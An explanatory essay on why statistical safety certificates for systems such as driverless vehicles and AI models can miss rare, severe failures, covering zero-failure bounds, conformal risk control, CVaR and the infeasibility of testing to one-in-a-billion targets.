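# Why statistical safety certification can miss rare catastrophes, and what adaptive search changes

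## What a safety certificate claims and what it means for it to be blind

Statistical safety certification uses test results to support a numerical claim about how often a system will fail, or how much harm it will do, once people rely on it. Engineers make such claims about aircraft, nuclear plants and road vehicles, and researchers have proposed similar ones for advanced AI systems. But a certificate can be mathematically correct and still provide almost no information about failures so rare that the tests will probably not include one, and so severe that a single one outweighs everything the tests did include.

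Suppose the maker of a driverless vehicle wants to put it on public roads. The maker first runs it through n trips in a simulator, say 10,000, then counts the trips that end badly and uses the count to calculate a number to show the regulator.

### What goes into the certificate

Every simulated trip needs a route, weather, traffic and behaviour for other road users. The simulator picks these at random, and for the results to apply to real roads, it has to pick them about as often as they occur there. The *operating distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the vehicle meets different situations in real use. Software engineers call it the operational profile. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, distinguish it from the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the designers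 built the vehicle. That range may include night driving in rain at up to 50 km/h, but it doesn't specify how often those conditions occur, and without those frequencies nobody can turn a count of failed tests into a probability of failure in use.

The *failure probability*, p, is the chance that one trip from the operating distribution ends in failure. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) writes p as the average, or expected value, of a function f(x) that equals 1 if trip x ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The plain Monte Carlo method estimates p by running n trips and dividing the number of failures by n. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios give an estimate of 3.4%. The assessor decides what counts as a failure (a crash, a near-miss, a human taking the wheel) and what counts as one trial. The usual formulas also assume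 that trials are independent and that p stays constant, but a software update or a change in the surroundings can violate these assumptions.

The failure probability p does not measure how bad a failure is. A vehicle that scrapes a kerb on one trip in 10,000 has the same p as one that kills a pedestrian equally often. *Severity* is the size of the harm, and *expected loss* is the probability-weighted average of severity over all trials. If we assume, for illustration, that a scrape costs $500 and a death costs $10 million, the first vehicle has an expected loss of 5 cents a trip and the second has an expected loss of $1,000 a trip.

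Test records often don't specify what kind of failure took place, which causes problems of its own. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider an on-board monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers, which an assessor cannot tell apart if the log shows only "four failures". The paper shows that even cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

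Suppose the 10,000 trips produce no failures. The estimate is zero, but no careful engineer would put zero on a certificate. The certificate usually gives an upper limit with a stated *confidence*, which here is about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure. If the maker repeated the campaign many times, with new trips and a new limit each time, the limit would be at or above the true p in at least 95% of the campaigns. The 95% is not the probability that this particular vehicle meets this particular limit. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs Bayesian methods and some prior belief about the vehicle.

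A *certificate* is a statement that a system's failure probability or expected loss is at most a given value, with a given confidence, under stated conditions. For the vehicle, it might state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000 trips for this version of the software in these cities. A certificate is narrower than a safety case, which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe as a structured rationale that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. They ask for an estimated probability of catastrophe below some threshold, such as 0.1%, over a fixed period of deployment. A developer could use a certificate as one piece of evidence for such a claim.

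### Right on average

Statisticians call an estimator *unbiased* if its estimates average out to the true value over repeated campaigns. An unbiased estimator can still be wrong in every campaign. Suppose a failure occurs on one trip in a million, and each campaign has 10,000 trips. About 99% of campaigns will have no failures and give an estimate of 0. About 1% will have one failure and give an estimate of 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. The average over all campaigns is the true value, one in a million, but no single campaign can give that estimate, because 10,000 trips can only produce 0, 1 in 10,000, 2 in 10,000 and so on. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about small samples, writing that when the failure probability is very small, "such inaccuracy will be the norm".

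A confidence limit is *valid* if it holds as often as the stated confidence requires. Valid limits have the same restriction, because validity describes how often limits hold over many campaigns, and the maker runs only one.

### Black swan blindness

A *tail event* is a severe outcome that is rare under the operating distribution. A procedure has *black swan blindness* towards a tail event if, with high probability, it would issue the same certificate whether or not the event is possible. This is a working definition, as neither statisticians nor safety engineers have an established term for the property.

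To see the definition at work, picture two vehicles that are alike except for one fault in the second vehicle's software. On one trip in a million, a particular mix of glare and road markings makes the second vehicle accelerate into a crowd. Put both vehicles through the same 10,000 trips, with the same random draws. Their results can differ only if at least one of those trips triggers the fault. The chance that none does is

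(1 − p)^n = (0.999999)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

So in 99 campaigns out of 100, the two vehicles produce identical test records, and any rule that uses only the record, whether frequentist or Bayesian, must give them identical certificates.

The certificate can be true of both vehicles, because a failure probability of one in a million is well under the limit of 3 in 10,000, and it never ruled out the fault. A limit on expected loss can't be defended this way. If the fault does $1 billion of damage each time, it adds $1,000 to the expected loss of every trip. A certificate that put the expected loss at no more than $1 a trip could be right for the sound vehicle but would be wrong by a factor of about a thousand for the faulty one, and 99 times out of 100 the two would receive the same certificate. Only an assumption from outside the tests could prevent this, such as a ceiling on the damage one trip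 can do. A reader assessing any method in this field should therefore ask which assumption lets it cover events rarer than about one in the number of tests run.

How blind a test campaign is to a fault depends on how rare the fault is and how many trips the campaign includes. The same 10,000 trips would have less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand fault, but a 99% chance of missing the one-in-a-million fault. With 100,000 trips, the chance of missing the one-in-a-million fault falls to 90%, and with a million trips it falls to 37%. A fleet that completes a million trips a month would encounter that fault about once a month on average.

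Most rare faults do not deserve this much worry. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. They point out that engineers who fix only bugs like these may barely improve safety in use. This seems right when all failures are about equally harmful. It does not apply to an equally rare fault that kills many people, which is why the definition of a tail event requires severity as well as rarity.

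### What other writers mean by a black swan

The name comes from a literature in which "black swan" has several meanings. Europeans thought all swans were white until Dutch sailors found black ones in Australia in the 17th century, and the bird became a stock example of a general rule that one observation can overturn. The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb gave the phrase its modern sense in *The Black Swan* (2007), where it means an event that is outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and prompts people to find explanations afterwards. In Taleb's account the surprise depends on the observer, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for most people but not for the men who planned them.

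Terje Aven, a Norwegian professor of risk analysis, treats surprise as relative to what someone knows. His *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015) distinguishes events unknown to everyone, events unknown to the analyst but known to others, and events the analyst knows about but judges to have a negligible probability. *Black Swans* (2017), a Norwegian Oil and Gas Association report to which Aven contributed, gives the example of people who drink every day from a container of water until one day the liquid in it is poison. If the analysts had never heard of that liquid but other specialists had, the event was unknown only to the analysts. If the analysts had listed the liquid but excluded it on physical grounds that turned out not to apply, they knew about the event but judged its probability negligible. The association also counts unforeseen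 combinations of familiar faults as surprises, citing the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, though how foreseeable such disasters are is disputed.

The same report has an example more relevant to testing. Until about 1960, engineers accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air, but the experiments supporting this belief used too little gas. Each gas has a critical diameter, a minimum size below which a continuous detonation cannot take place. Later trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open. Repeating the early experiments a thousand times at the same scale would presumably have made engineers more confident without revealing their error.

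Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, propose keeping "black swan" for events unknown to everyone, and consider the wider definition counterproductive in risk management. The choice of definition matters less for certification than it might seem, because a procedure can be blind to an event that surprises nobody. For example, the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association uses "perfect storm" for a rare event whose causes experts understand and whose probability they can calculate closely, such as an extreme wave at an offshore platform. Such an event is not a black swan in Aven's sense, but a test campaign that is too short will still miss it. Black swan blindness is therefore a property of the procedure and does not depend on what the people running it know.

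Clymer and colleagues come closest to this in their work on AI systems. They define a black swan as a rare but catastrophic failure that may not appear in evaluation but then occurs in deployment, because deployment contains many more inputs. They compare it to a brake cable failure so rare that it never happens in testing but does happen once the manufacturer has sold enough cars. They treat distribution shift, where deployment differs systematically from the tests, as a separate problem.

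*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that black swans can arise even in an unchanging environment, because people misperceive both the likelihood of an event and its value. It formally defines a black swan as an event whose true loss far exceeds its perceived loss, and whose probability is small but positive, yet given a weight of exactly zero by the perceiver. The paper also proves that as an agent gathers more data, its estimates converge on the world as the agent perceives it. Under certain conditions, the gap between that world and the real one stays above a fixed minimum, however much data the agent gathers. For example, if a vehicle maker's simulator scores a fatal collision as a minor one, more trips will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

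The examples in the paper are less convincing than the theorem. Lee and colleagues present the collapse of Lehman Brothers as a case in which only investors' perception changed during the final 72 hours. But a bank depends on others being willing to lend to it, so a change in perception changes its real position, and calling that environment static is a stretch. Their insurance example even seems to show the opposite error. They expect most people to pay a premium of 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 10. People who do so give a rare loss too much weight, whereas the definition requires people who ignore it. The theorems do not settle how often perception fails in the way the definition requires, which is a question for experiments.

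Simulated testing can show how a vehicle responds to a tail event only if someone has built that event into the simulator. For example, a wheel rarely comes off a lorry and bounces across the central barrier, but engineers can anticipate this, simulate it and give it a frequency. With 100 million trips, or a better way of choosing trips, they would probably learn how the vehicle responds. A situation that nobody thought to include has zero probability in the simulator, so the chance of missing it in n trips is (1 − 0)^n, which equals 1 however large n becomes.

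Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018), in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, reserve "black swan" for events that an observer cannot imagine and so cannot take into account in any decision. This is a stronger condition than uncertainty as decision theorists usually understand it, where all the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. The distinction is useful, but their claimed proof that unimaginable events must occur is harder to accept because it rests on the axiom that for every event that occurs, a worse one occurs too.

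### Four routes to blindness

A certificate for the vehicle can be blind to rare catastrophes in four ways. An average over all trips dilutes a catastrophe that happens on very few of them. A test of 10,000 trips will probably not include a one-in-a-million failure. If the maker extrapolates from the milder crashes on record to the worst ones, the result depends on an assumed shape for a tail that nobody has observed. And if the simulator or the statistical model omits the conditions in which the vehicle fails, more trips of the same kind cannot reveal the failure.

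## Why a guarantee about the average can hide a catastrophe

Suppose the driverless vehicle can fail in two ways. On one trip in 1,000 it has a minor failure, such as scraping a kerb, that costs 1 unit. On one trip in a million it causes a catastrophe that costs 10,000 units. The expected loss per trip is

(1/1,000 × 1) + (1/1,000,000 × 10,000) = 0.001 + 0.010 = 0.011.

The catastrophe accounts for about 91% of the expected loss but only about one failure in 1,000.

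The maker doesn't know these figures, so it estimates the expected loss by running 10,000 test trips and averaging the losses. About 99% of such test campaigns will contain no catastrophe and around ten minor failures, giving an average of about 0.001, one-eleventh of the true value. Nearly all the others will contain one catastrophe, which adds 10,000/10,000 = 1 to the average and makes the estimate about 90 times the true value. The estimator is unbiased, but in practice no single campaign of this size produces an estimate close to 0.011.

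Error bars don't reveal the problem. Engineers normally judge the precision of an average from the spread of the losses they observed. In a campaign with ten minor failures and no catastrophe, this gives a standard error of about 0.0003 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.0004 to 0.0016. The true value is more than 30 of these standard errors above the estimate. The real standard error is about 0.1, some 300 times larger, because it depends on squared losses, which come almost entirely from the catastrophe. Reducing it to a tenth of the expected loss would take more than 80 million trips.

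Comparisons between versions can go wrong in the same way. If a software update halves the chance of a minor failure but doubles the chance of a catastrophe, the expected loss rises from 0.011 to 0.0205. But the measured average loss will typically fall, from about 0.001 to about 0.0005, so the more dangerous version will usually look safer.

### Averaging over situations

An average can also hide failures that the tests did include. Suppose a certificate limits the failure probability to 1%, and dense fog makes up 0.5% of trips. The vehicle could fail on every foggy trip and still meet the limit, as long as it failed on no more than about 0.5% of the others. A test campaign of 10,000 trips would include about 50 in fog, and the vehicle would fail on all of them. The certificate would still be correct, because it gives a single number for all conditions. Sorting the results by weather would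 reveal the problem, if the logs recorded the weather.

A *marginal guarantee* holds on average over all situations, while a *conditional guarantee* holds within each one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a likely range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg. With a 95% marginal guarantee, the ranges are right for 95% of patients overall. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

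A conditional guarantee would be better, but none can be both useful and *distribution-free*, meaning valid whatever probability distribution produced the data. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vladimir Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman: any method with such a guarantee must give ranges of infinite average length at almost every value of a continuous feature. When a feature such as road brightness varies continuously, no past case matches the new one exactly, so the data can't rule out an abrupt change at that value. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the mean or median within a situation. These results matter for certificates because the expected loss in a given situation is such a mean.

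The impossibility does not extend to recurring categories such as "fog". A maker can test each named category separately, but must collect enough trips in every one. A maker can also protect every group that makes up at least some fraction δ of cases, without naming the groups in advance, by tightening the marginal guarantee. If the overall error rate is at most αδ, then no group of at least that size can have an error rate above α, even if every error falls inside it. To hold errors to 5% in every group of at least 10%, the overall rate has to be 0.5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can give ranges that are meaningfully shorter on average.

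Holding errors to 5% in every group that makes up at least one in 1,000 cases means holding the overall error rate to one in 20,000. The usual tool for distribution-free ranges is *conformal prediction*, which sets their width using a held-out sample of n calibration cases. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) points out that the standard version gives infinitely wide ranges once the permitted error rate falls below 1/(n + 1). The maker would therefore need about 20,000 calibration cases to get a finite range.

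Barber and colleagues also study a less demanding guarantee that protects only a restricted collection of groups, for example patients similar to the one in the doctor's office. How demanding it is depends on how complex the collection is. But somebody has to choose the collection, or a measure of similarity, and tests can't show that the choice covers the situation in which the vehicle fails.

### How conformal risk control works

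Conformal prediction limits how often a method is wrong. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends it to limit expected loss, so that some errors can count more than others. The method selects a caution setting, λ, for an existing system. A higher λ might make the vehicle stop and call a human operator more readily.

The maker collects n calibration trips and works out the loss Lᵢ(λ) that trip i would cause at each setting. These trips and the next one have to be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one operating distribution satisfy this, but the condition can fail when use differs from test. The loss on a trip must never rise as λ rises. No loss may exceed a known cap, B, and the most cautious setting must always meet the target. The maker then chooses a target a for the expected loss and picks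 the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ a.

If no setting satisfies the inequality, the maker uses the most cautious one. The theorem guarantees that the expected loss on the next trip is at most a.

The B in the formula stands in for the loss on the next trip, which nobody has observed yet. Someone who already knew that loss could choose the smallest λ at which the average of all n + 1 losses was at most a. Because the trips are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that λ is also at most a. The maker doesn't know the next loss and uses B, which is at least as large, so the maker's λ is at least as cautious. Extra caution never raises the loss, so the expected loss is still at most a.

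In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to software that marks polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the fraction of a polyp's pixels that the software missed, so the maximum loss, B, was 1. They used 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the software missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Theory predicts an average this close to the target. When the losses are independent and vary smoothly enough, the expected loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below the target, or about 0.2 percentage points here.

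The requirement that loss never rises with caution is easy to break. A vehicle that brakes more readily may hit fewer pedestrians but be hit from behind more often. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the requirement, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. To fix this, they replace each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with adjusting only the average loss, which is less conservative but gives a guarantee only as n grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) rely instead on stability, which roughly means that changing one calibration case has little effect on the outcome. Prinster and colleagues still require a cap on the loss.

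### How many trips a severe loss requires

Suppose the calibration trips produce no loss at all. The sum in the formula is then zero, which leaves B/(n + 1) ≤ a, or

n ≥ B/a − 1.

If a catastrophe can cause a loss of 10,000 and the target is 0.001, the maker needs 9,999,999 trips, all with zero loss. With 10,000 trips, the lowest target the method can support is about 1. If the maker asks for 0.001 anyway, the method selects the most cautious setting, which might mean leaving the vehicle parked. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes the equivalent condition for losses between 0 and 1, where the maximum loss B is 1.

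The theorem therefore accounts fully for severity, and a maker who enters the true cap gets no false assurance from it. The cap also lets the method cover events rarer than one in n, because the loss on the next trip is at most B and that trip has a weight of only 1/(n + 1) in the average. The figure of ten million is the number of trips over which a single catastrophe with a loss of 10,000 would by itself bring the average loss to the target of 0.001.

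A better rule could reduce the number, but not by much. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to redistribute the part of the loss allowance that the standard method often leaves unused. In an image classification test with 50 calibration images and a target of 15%, this raised the mean loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and shrank the average set of candidate labels from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

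There is a limit to how far any such improvement could reduce the number of trips needed when catastrophes are possible. Suppose a distribution-free rule responds to n loss-free trips by choosing a setting at which a catastrophe with loss B is still possible. If the catastrophe has probability p at that setting and nothing else causes a loss, the n trips are loss-free with probability (1 − p)^n, and the expected loss on the next trip is then pB. The overall expected loss is therefore at least (1 − p)^n × pB. The rule's guarantee must hold for every p, including p = 1/(n + 1), where this bound is about B/(2.7n). With B = 10,000 and a limit on expected loss of a = 0.001, the maker therefore needs at least 3.7 million trips under any such rule.

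The guarantee also averages over calibration samples, and a maker usually has only one. Pasche and colleagues give the formula for how the true error rate varies between samples when each output is scored as either right or wrong. By that formula, if the permitted error rate is one in 1,000 and each sample has 999 cases, the true rate will be above one in 1,000 for about 37% of samples and above three in 1,000 for about 5%.

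### Scoring every failure alike

Published applications often don't need many calibration cases because their losses cannot exceed 1. All four examples in the original paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues have such losses. Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, use a language model to turn plain-language instructions into formal specifications for a vehicle's controller. The loss is 1 if their system issues a controller whose specification doesn't guarantee what the user intended, and 0 otherwise. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, use conformal risk control to decide when a language model should hand a question to a more cautious model or a person. They say that calibration takes only a few hundred examples, which is consistent with the formula's minimum of 99 for B = 1 and a target of 1%.

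Scoring every failure as 1 and every success as 0 is reasonable when all failures do about equal harm. In one application by Prinster and colleagues, a failure is a proposed protein that can't be made, and one such protein probably wastes about as much effort as another. The harm from a vehicle's failures varies far more. If the maker scores both the scraped kerb and the catastrophe as 1, a campaign with ten minor failures gives (10 + 1)/10,001, or about 0.0011, and the method accepts a target of 0.002 for the failure probability. The true failure probability is 0.001001, which meets the target. The maker would get the same result if the catastrophe did 10 billion units of harm instead of 10,000.

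Capping the loss below its true maximum has a similar effect. If the maker records every loss above 10 as 10, the same campaign gives (10 + 10)/10,001, or about 0.002. This is a valid limit on the capped loss, which averages 0.00101, but the real expected loss is more than five times the limit. Neither mistake is a flaw in the theorem, whose formula would again require about ten million trips if the maker counted only catastrophes as failures and set the target at one in ten million.

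Abstention can also lower a system's failure rate. Bayat and Jungers' guarantee covers the probability that the system issues a controller and that the controller violates the user's intention. Declining to issue one counts as zero loss. If the system issued controllers for only a tenth of requests, a 5% limit would allow half of the issued controllers to be wrong. They therefore also report the issuance rate.

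### Bounding the tail instead

Safety engineers could limit the worst outcomes instead of the average. Finance has two standard measures for this. *Value at risk* (VaR) at level β is the loss that a trip stays at or below with probability β, so at β = 0.99 only the worst 1% of trips can exceed it. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level β is the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − β of trips. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prefer CVaR because VaR doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are.

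The table below gives each measure for the vehicle with two kinds of failure. Its last column shows what the maker would calculate from 10,000 trips with ten minor failures and no catastrophe.

| Level β | Trips averaged for CVaR | True VaR | True CVaR | CVaR from the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | worst 1 in 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | worst 1 in 100 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | worst 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
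| 0.9999 | worst 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 101 | 1 |

VaR doesn't reflect the catastrophe at any of the four levels. CVaR does, but the campaign still underestimates it by a factor of 11 in the first three rows and about 100 in the last. All the losses fall within the worst 1% of trips, so CVaR at 0.99 is the average loss multiplied by 100. Like the average, a CVaR estimate can't account for a catastrophe that is missing from the data.

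Several recent methods do better than plain averaging, because they attach a guarantee to CVaR. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, start from a standard formula:

CVaR = the minimum over t of [ t + E max(L − t, 0) / (1 − β) ].

Here L is the loss, E is the expected value, and t is a threshold for the tail. Any fixed t gives a value at or above the true CVaR. With t fixed, the expression in brackets is an ordinary expected loss, so conformal risk control can limit it.

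The guarantee for CVaR also depends on the cap B, and dividing B by 1 − β makes it larger. If the calibration trips show no loss, the best choice is t = 0, and the requirement becomes n ≥ B/((1 − β)a) − 1, where a is now the target for CVaR. When losses are this rare, a CVaR target of 0.01 at β = 0.9 corresponds to a target of 0.001 for the overall average. With B = 10,000, the maker again needs ten million trips.

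Chen and colleagues tested their version on toxic language. They drew 10,000 prompts, generated 40 responses to each with the model Llama 2 7B, and used 60% of the prompts to set a filter and the rest to test it. Because human ratings are expensive, they used an automatic toxicity scorer in place of human raters and a deliberately biased copy of it to do the filtering. The method kept CVaR within the target on the test prompts with β at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and targets from 0.15 to 0.35. But even at β = 0.9, the tail includes the worst 400 of the 4,000 test prompts, whereas the vehicle's catastrophe would probably not occur once in 4,000 trips.

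Chen and colleagues' main guarantee also holds only in the limit of large samples, and it estimates its margin of error from the observed losses. That margin will be too small when the sample contains no catastrophe, as in the vehicle example. They offer two alternatives that are valid for finite samples, and both assign the highest possible loss to the unobserved top of the distribution. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the simpler one treats roughly the worst 1.75% of outcomes as maximally toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, its upper bound on CVaR at β = 0.9 therefore can't fall below about 0.175, even if every observed loss is zero. At β = 0.99 the bound is uninformative because it is always 1, the top of the scale.

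*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) covers *spectral risk measures*, a broader family that includes CVaR. These are weighted averages that give worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. Eom and Ersal simulated a vehicle trying to avoid a moving obstacle whose position it predicted with an error of half a metre in each direction. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and CVaR at 0.9, the share of runs that broke the risk limit fell from 52.9% under an existing planner to 6.0%, and the share that avoided the obstacle rose from 67.5% to 100%. Eom and Ersal attribute the remaining 6.0% to their guarantee being marginal, which means that it holds on average over all obstacle trajectories but not for each one.

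This is a strong result against a systematic prediction error, which shows up in nearly every calibration run, but weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. In a companion test with stationary obstacles, Eom and Ersal drew the position errors from a bell-shaped distribution, which has no maximum, and then restricted them so that B was 5. With 1,000 calibration cases, the allowance for the unseen case is only about 0.05. If B were 10,000, the same formula would give about 99.

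Another approach drops the exchangeability assumption and adjusts the system during use. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) update a caution setting after every round. They prove that the CVaR of the losses incurred over T rounds exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary picks the losses, as long as they stay within a known range. In tests at β = 0.85, the method kept CVaR close to 0.1 for a toxicity filter. It also kept the average tail loss near its target of 0.01 for a portfolio of US shares and government bonds between 1991 and 2025, although tail losses rose somewhat in crises such as 2008.

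The theoretical margin is much looser than these results suggest. At β = 0.85, its leading term is about 13.7/√T on a scale where the largest loss is 1. After 10,000 rounds, the allowed excess is still about 0.14, which is more than the toxicity target. The margin also grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. In addition, the method responds to a loss only after it has happened. This is acceptable for a portfolio that can recover from a bad day, but a vehicle maker would want to prevent even the first catastrophe.

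All of these methods need a cap, so it matters where the cap comes from. The designers of a toxicity score set its maximum. Yeh and colleagues had to find a cap for a battery that buys and sells electricity. They chose 100 at full trading size because no loss in their training and validation data had exceeded it. They set CVaR targets of 2, 5 and 10 at levels of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, met all of them in tests, and improved the average result by 7.2% to 22.6% over applying the limit to an already trained model. But a price spike beyond anything in their training and validation data could cause a loss above 100, and the guarantee would then no longer apply. Some kinds of harm may have no defensible cap, and if severity has no finite mean, CVaR is infinite too.

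## How much failure-free testing a rare event requires

People who test a very safe system will usually see no failures at all. What they can conclude from this depends on how many independent trials they ran. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

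(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Conversely, n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on p. This limit, called the *zero-failure bound*, is 3 in 10,000 for the driverless vehicle's 10,000 trips.

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Trials without failure, 99% confidence | Trials with one failure, 95% confidence |
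|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

A single failure raises the amount of testing required by a little under 60%, provided the developer does not change the system. If the developer fixes the fault, the system is a new version and, strictly speaking, testing has to start again from zero.

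Aviation usually limits failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe to one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the US guidance behind this figure excluded software faults, and argue that the target isn't unreasonably strict. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime, it allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But if each hour counts as one trial, the zero-failure bound requires three billion failure-free hours, which would take about 340,000 years with one unit, or 340 years with a thousand units running day and night.

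### How the choice of inequality matters

Lower reliability targets are feasible to test. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the UK nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that rate requires about 30,000 demands without a failure.

An assessor who used *Hoeffding's inequality* would get a very different answer. This is a standard tool for averages of quantities with a known range. For quantities between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting the observed failure rate to zero, t to 1 in 10,000 and the chance to 5% gives

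n = ln(20) / (2t²) ≈ 150 million.

This is 5,000 times as many trials for the same claim. The inequality has to hold for every distribution between 0 and 1, including a fair coin toss, which has the largest possible variance. A failure that happens once in 10,000 trials has a variance about 2,500 times smaller, but this form of the inequality does not use that fact. The required n therefore grows with 1/p² instead of 1/p, and the gap widens as p gets smaller.

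In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification scheme for AI systems in which a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the developer shows by sampling that the system meets it. For an automatic emergency braking system, they use aviation's threshold of one in a billion. They write that the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance the sample size needed for 99% confidence, but they don't give the result, which is about 2.3 × 10^18 trials. At a million images a second, testing would take about 73,000 years, whereas the 4.6 billion trials required by the zero-failure bound would take under an hour and a half.

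Levy and Perl average a score for each image instead of counting failures, which gives them a reason not to use the zero-failure bound directly. But a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality covers such scores, and it reduces to (1 − p)^n when every score is zero. They acknowledge that the form they use is "notoriously conservative" and could keep safe models from being certified. At one in a billion, no model could pass in practice, however safe.

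The scores also depend on extrapolation. To score an image, the method perturbs it at random many times and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these values and estimates the chance of an error from the curve's tail. This lets it report probabilities far below one in the number of samples, but only by assuming that the curve keeps its shape beyond them. One in a billion lies about six standard deviations out, and 1,000 samples typically reach a little beyond three. To support the method, Levy and Perl cite a text experiment in which it estimated 94.44% and the true value was 94.61%. That is impressive for a robustness score, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion probability they want to certify.

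The target is one failure in a billion operating hours, but the method gives a failure rate per perturbed image, so the two can't be compared directly. If a camera supplied ten images a second and each was a separate chance to fail, the equivalent target would be about 3 failures per 100 trillion images.

### The case against relying on tests

Two 1993 papers argue that no feasible amount of testing can establish reliability at this level. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the requirement that a life-critical computer should have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. They also assume that engineers can treat software failures as random. Software doesn't wear out, but it receives a random stream of inputs, some of which trigger faults.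 If each input has the same probability p of causing a failure and the system handles K inputs an hour, the chance of a failure within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculate that, with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

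Most of the paper deals with ways of avoiding this conclusion. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, which engineers call *reliability growth modelling*. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight computer that reads ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10^−15 per input. Even if the trend continued perfectly for another eleven orders of magnitude, testers would still have to wait for the last few bugs to cause failures. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

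Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers find the frequent faults early, so each later fix takes longer and improves the system less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and testers can become confident that it hasn't only by running the system for a long time again.

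Redundancy looks more promising, but how much it helps depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of a failure in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

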